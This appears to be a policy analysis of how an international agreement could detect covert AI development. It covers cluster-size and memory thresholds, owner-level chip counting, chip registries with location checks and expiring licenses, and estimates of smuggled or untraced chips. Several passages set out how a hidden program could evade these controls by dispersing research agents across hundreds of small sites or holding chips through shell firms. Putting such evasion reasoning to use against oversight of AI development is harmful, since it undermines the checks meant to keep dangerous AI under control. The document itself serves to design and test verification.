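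Many people would object that a limit of 16 H100s is already too low. Above that size, the draft requires owners to move their chips into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a mid-sized company might well spend. The limit has also become stricter as chips have improved. It allows two standard servers of eight H100s, but not one server of eight B200s, which has the peak speed of about 18 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement costs more as a limit falls, because more owners can break it.

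The number of owners affected may still be manageable. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize it, write that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centers that governments could easily declare. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the other 1% would be about 220,000, enough for at most 14,000 groups of more than 16. Regulators could register that many, although the 99% is a rough estimate.

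Raising the limit would make it much less effective, because a site with 100 H100s can hold any model now available for download while also training small models.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, the threshold would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They want to restrict research largely to avoid this. A covert program that evaded the threshold and used research agents to find better algorithms would therefore also make the threshold less effective.

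### Limiting memory as well as speed

Rahman notes that every earlier threshold for clusters, proposed or enacted, measured only computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so a group of them could count as fewer than 16 H100s while holding more than three times as much data. MIRI has therefore amended the definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

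MIRI made this change to counter dispersed training. Rahman calculates that the change cuts the largest model a site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. He also calculates that a covert program would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Four of the seven arrangements in Rahman's main cost estimates, including the one with 34 sites, use sites that the amended definition would cover.

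Estimates of the extra cost differ. MIRI wrote in April that the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. A month later, Rahman put the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. Neither source explains the difference. Designers should probably plan on the lower figure, which comes from the more detailed account.

For inference, the amendment effectively caps the size of model that one unregistered site can run. This cap is much higher than the 91-billion-parameter limit for training. The table shows how much of the 1,280 GB would remain for the agents' working context after loading several large models.

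| Model | Parameters | Memory left at one byte per parameter | Memory left at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 609 GB | 944 GB |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | 240 GB | 760 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Doesn't fit | 480 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

A site within the limit could run the first three models in some form. It couldn't run a model of K3's size unless several sites shared a copy, which would slow the model down badly. Without the amendment, a site of older chips could have held K3 and still counted as fewer than 16 H100s.

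An organizer who wanted to run the largest models would therefore have to break the rule at every site. Suppose each site had 32 H100s, enough for a compressed copy of K3. The running example would then have about 312 sites, and inspectors could prove a violation by finding any one of them, without connecting it to the others. If they had a 0.5% chance of finding each site in a year, they would have about a 79% chance of proving at least one violation. That compares with about 27% for 625 sites of 16 H100s, where perhaps one find in ten would yield proof.

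Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a limit in gigabytes also doesn't loosen when chips improve. But developers keep making smaller models more capable, so the agents that fit within 1,280 GB will improve unless the agreement slows that progress too.

The burden on others seems small. Rahman notes that workstations and single eight-H100 servers are well under the limit, and that graphics-rendering farms use a different kind of memory. The people newly affected would mostly be owners of chips with unusually large memories, such as a laboratory with two servers of eight H200s. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, but this doesn't match the amendment, under which seventeen H100s, with 1,360 GB, would be over the limit.

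### Counting all of an owner's chips

Another fix is to apply the limit to all the chips one owner controls, wherever they are. The owner of 625 sites with 16 chips each would have 625 times the limit, and inspectors wouldn't have to show that the sites worked together. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's view that an agreement has to monitor every combination of chips large enough to violate it.

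Organizations that have small clusters in several places, such as universities, hospital groups and companies with many offices, would have to keep an inventory and report it. People with a single workstation wouldn't be affected.

An owner can evade this rule by holding chips through other companies. If 625 firms each held 16 chips, every one would be within the limit on paper. Authorities would have to find out who really controlled the firms, as November's remote-access rule already requires chip exporters to do for their customers.

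Purchase records can reveal even very small numbers of restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, and the buyers obtained them through uncredentialed companies as part of much larger contracts. However, these buyers were following normal procurement rules, which a secret program wouldn't do, and 56 chips are a tiny fraction of the chips smuggled.

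Counting chips by owner helps little against a government, because it controls its own company registers and can assign chips to any ministry. For a state, the useful total is the number of chips in the country.

### Counting chips instead of sites

Chip accounting provides that total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to stay feasible for now, even as thresholds fall, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the fast memory.

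If governments can monitor every new chip, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. After that, a covert program can't add to its hidden chips or replace the ones that break. All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, tracking of chip production, or both.

Dispersal doesn't weaken this kind of accounting, because spreading 10,000 chips across 625 buildings doesn't change the total. It may even make the accounting more effective. The smallest sites get less work out of each chip, so a dispersed program needs more chips for the same output. Rahman makes the same argument about training.

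A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman describes two technical additions:

- **Location checks.** A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. Rahman expects authorities to be able to track down sites this way, although a delay alone would identify a region and not a building. If many chips stopped answering, that would be a warning in itself.
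- **Expiring licenses.** A chip would stop working unless the authority renewed its license from time to time. This would be especially useful against small sites, since nobody would have to find a chip to disable it.

Rahman also mentions a design that allows high-speed communication only within approved groups of chips. This design could obstruct dispersed training, but it would hinder dispersed research agents much less, because their sites exchange only text.

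Current chips don't have these features, and most can't gain them through an update, so the gap will last as long as today's chips remain useful. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that thieves can more easily steal enough chips in transit when a violation needs only a few, and that secret factories might eventually become possible. China makes its own AI chips, which other countries couldn't count without its cooperation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

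Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centers, which would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this to US controls on medicines such as Xanax, which answers the claim that such rules must reach into everyone's home. It also guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, though its author wrote some of Plan A and so isn't neutral. Sixteen-chip limits and owner inventories would affect far more organizations.

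Ordinary computers are a possible gap. Plan A leaves them alone because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could recruit that many in secret. If production grew to about twice today's level, the plan would cap it or have makers redesign the chips. This reasoning is about training, but a single powerful home computer can run a small model on its own. Ordinary computers could therefore become a problem sooner for inference if small models became good enough to do research.

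### How many chips might go uncounted

At best, chip accounting limits a covert program to the number of chips that the accounting misses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

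Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled to China. Counting chips that left legitimate supply chains gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and studying the Chinese resale market gave about 700,000. The combined estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. If the true number was at the upper end of the range, 1.6 million, most of China's AI computing would have been smuggled.

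The third estimate is the AI Futures Project's range for how much of the world's AI computing China could secretly divert, 0.1% to 1.4%. The table applies those percentages to the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, although the project's scenario starts later, when the stock would be larger.

| Source of uncounted chips | Amount | Sites of 16 it could fill |
|---|---|---|
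| Running example, for comparison | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 625 |
| Diversion by China before an agreement | 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents | 1,400 to 19,000 |
| Smuggling to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 18,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips with no traceable owner | About 1 million chips | About 60,000 |

The running example is smaller than any of these, at about 0.05% of the world's stock, so even competent accounting might miss it. Accounting could still give governments some confidence that no hidden program was a hundred times larger.

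The smuggling figure probably overstates what an agreement would miss. Those chips got past the export controls of one country, and Epoch AI notes that reselling them inside China is legal. Under an agreement, China would have promised to help count them. But smugglers had limited resources and had to work around the US government, while a state running a secret program could use its own customs officers and military.

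Comparing trade records can also expose missing chips without anyone finding a site. Epoch AI reported in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But even national totals remain uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds its own estimate so variable that it urges the US government to require customer checks at cloud companies.

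### What a small hidden share could achieve

The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips would escape but argues that they wouldn't be enough to matter for a long time. In one branch of its scenario, a covert program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, while the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The covert program therefore has one two-hundredth of the computing that everyone else uses for research. The project treats computing as a main driver of progress, so it expects such a program to need more than a decade.

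That argument is strongest if other developers keep improving their models. Plan A lets monitored companies do so under a ceiling that rises over time, so a covert program would have to catch up with them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop most progress, possibly for decades, so even slow gains could put a covert program ahead.

Ideas are also harder to contain than chips. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, and a covert program could read it too. The plan would therefore get most of the permitted progress from additional computing, which a covert program can't copy, and restrict new algorithms. But research agents might discover the restricted algorithms themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.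 Its inventors needed only one eight-chip machine. The likelihood of such a discovery depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which is still disputed.

Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A 0.25% share of the 2025 stock would be 55,000 H100-equivalents, but the same share of the stock in the 2029 scenario would be 500,000. Better algorithms could matter even more. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after five years 10,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that would take 2.4 million today, which is more than xAI's Colossus 2 has.

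Astral Codex Ten concedes that accounting would eventually fail for this reason. Once a university laboratory's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines, and no agreement between countries that distrust each other could rule that out. Plan A therefore aims to complete the work that requires the agreement within a decade or two.
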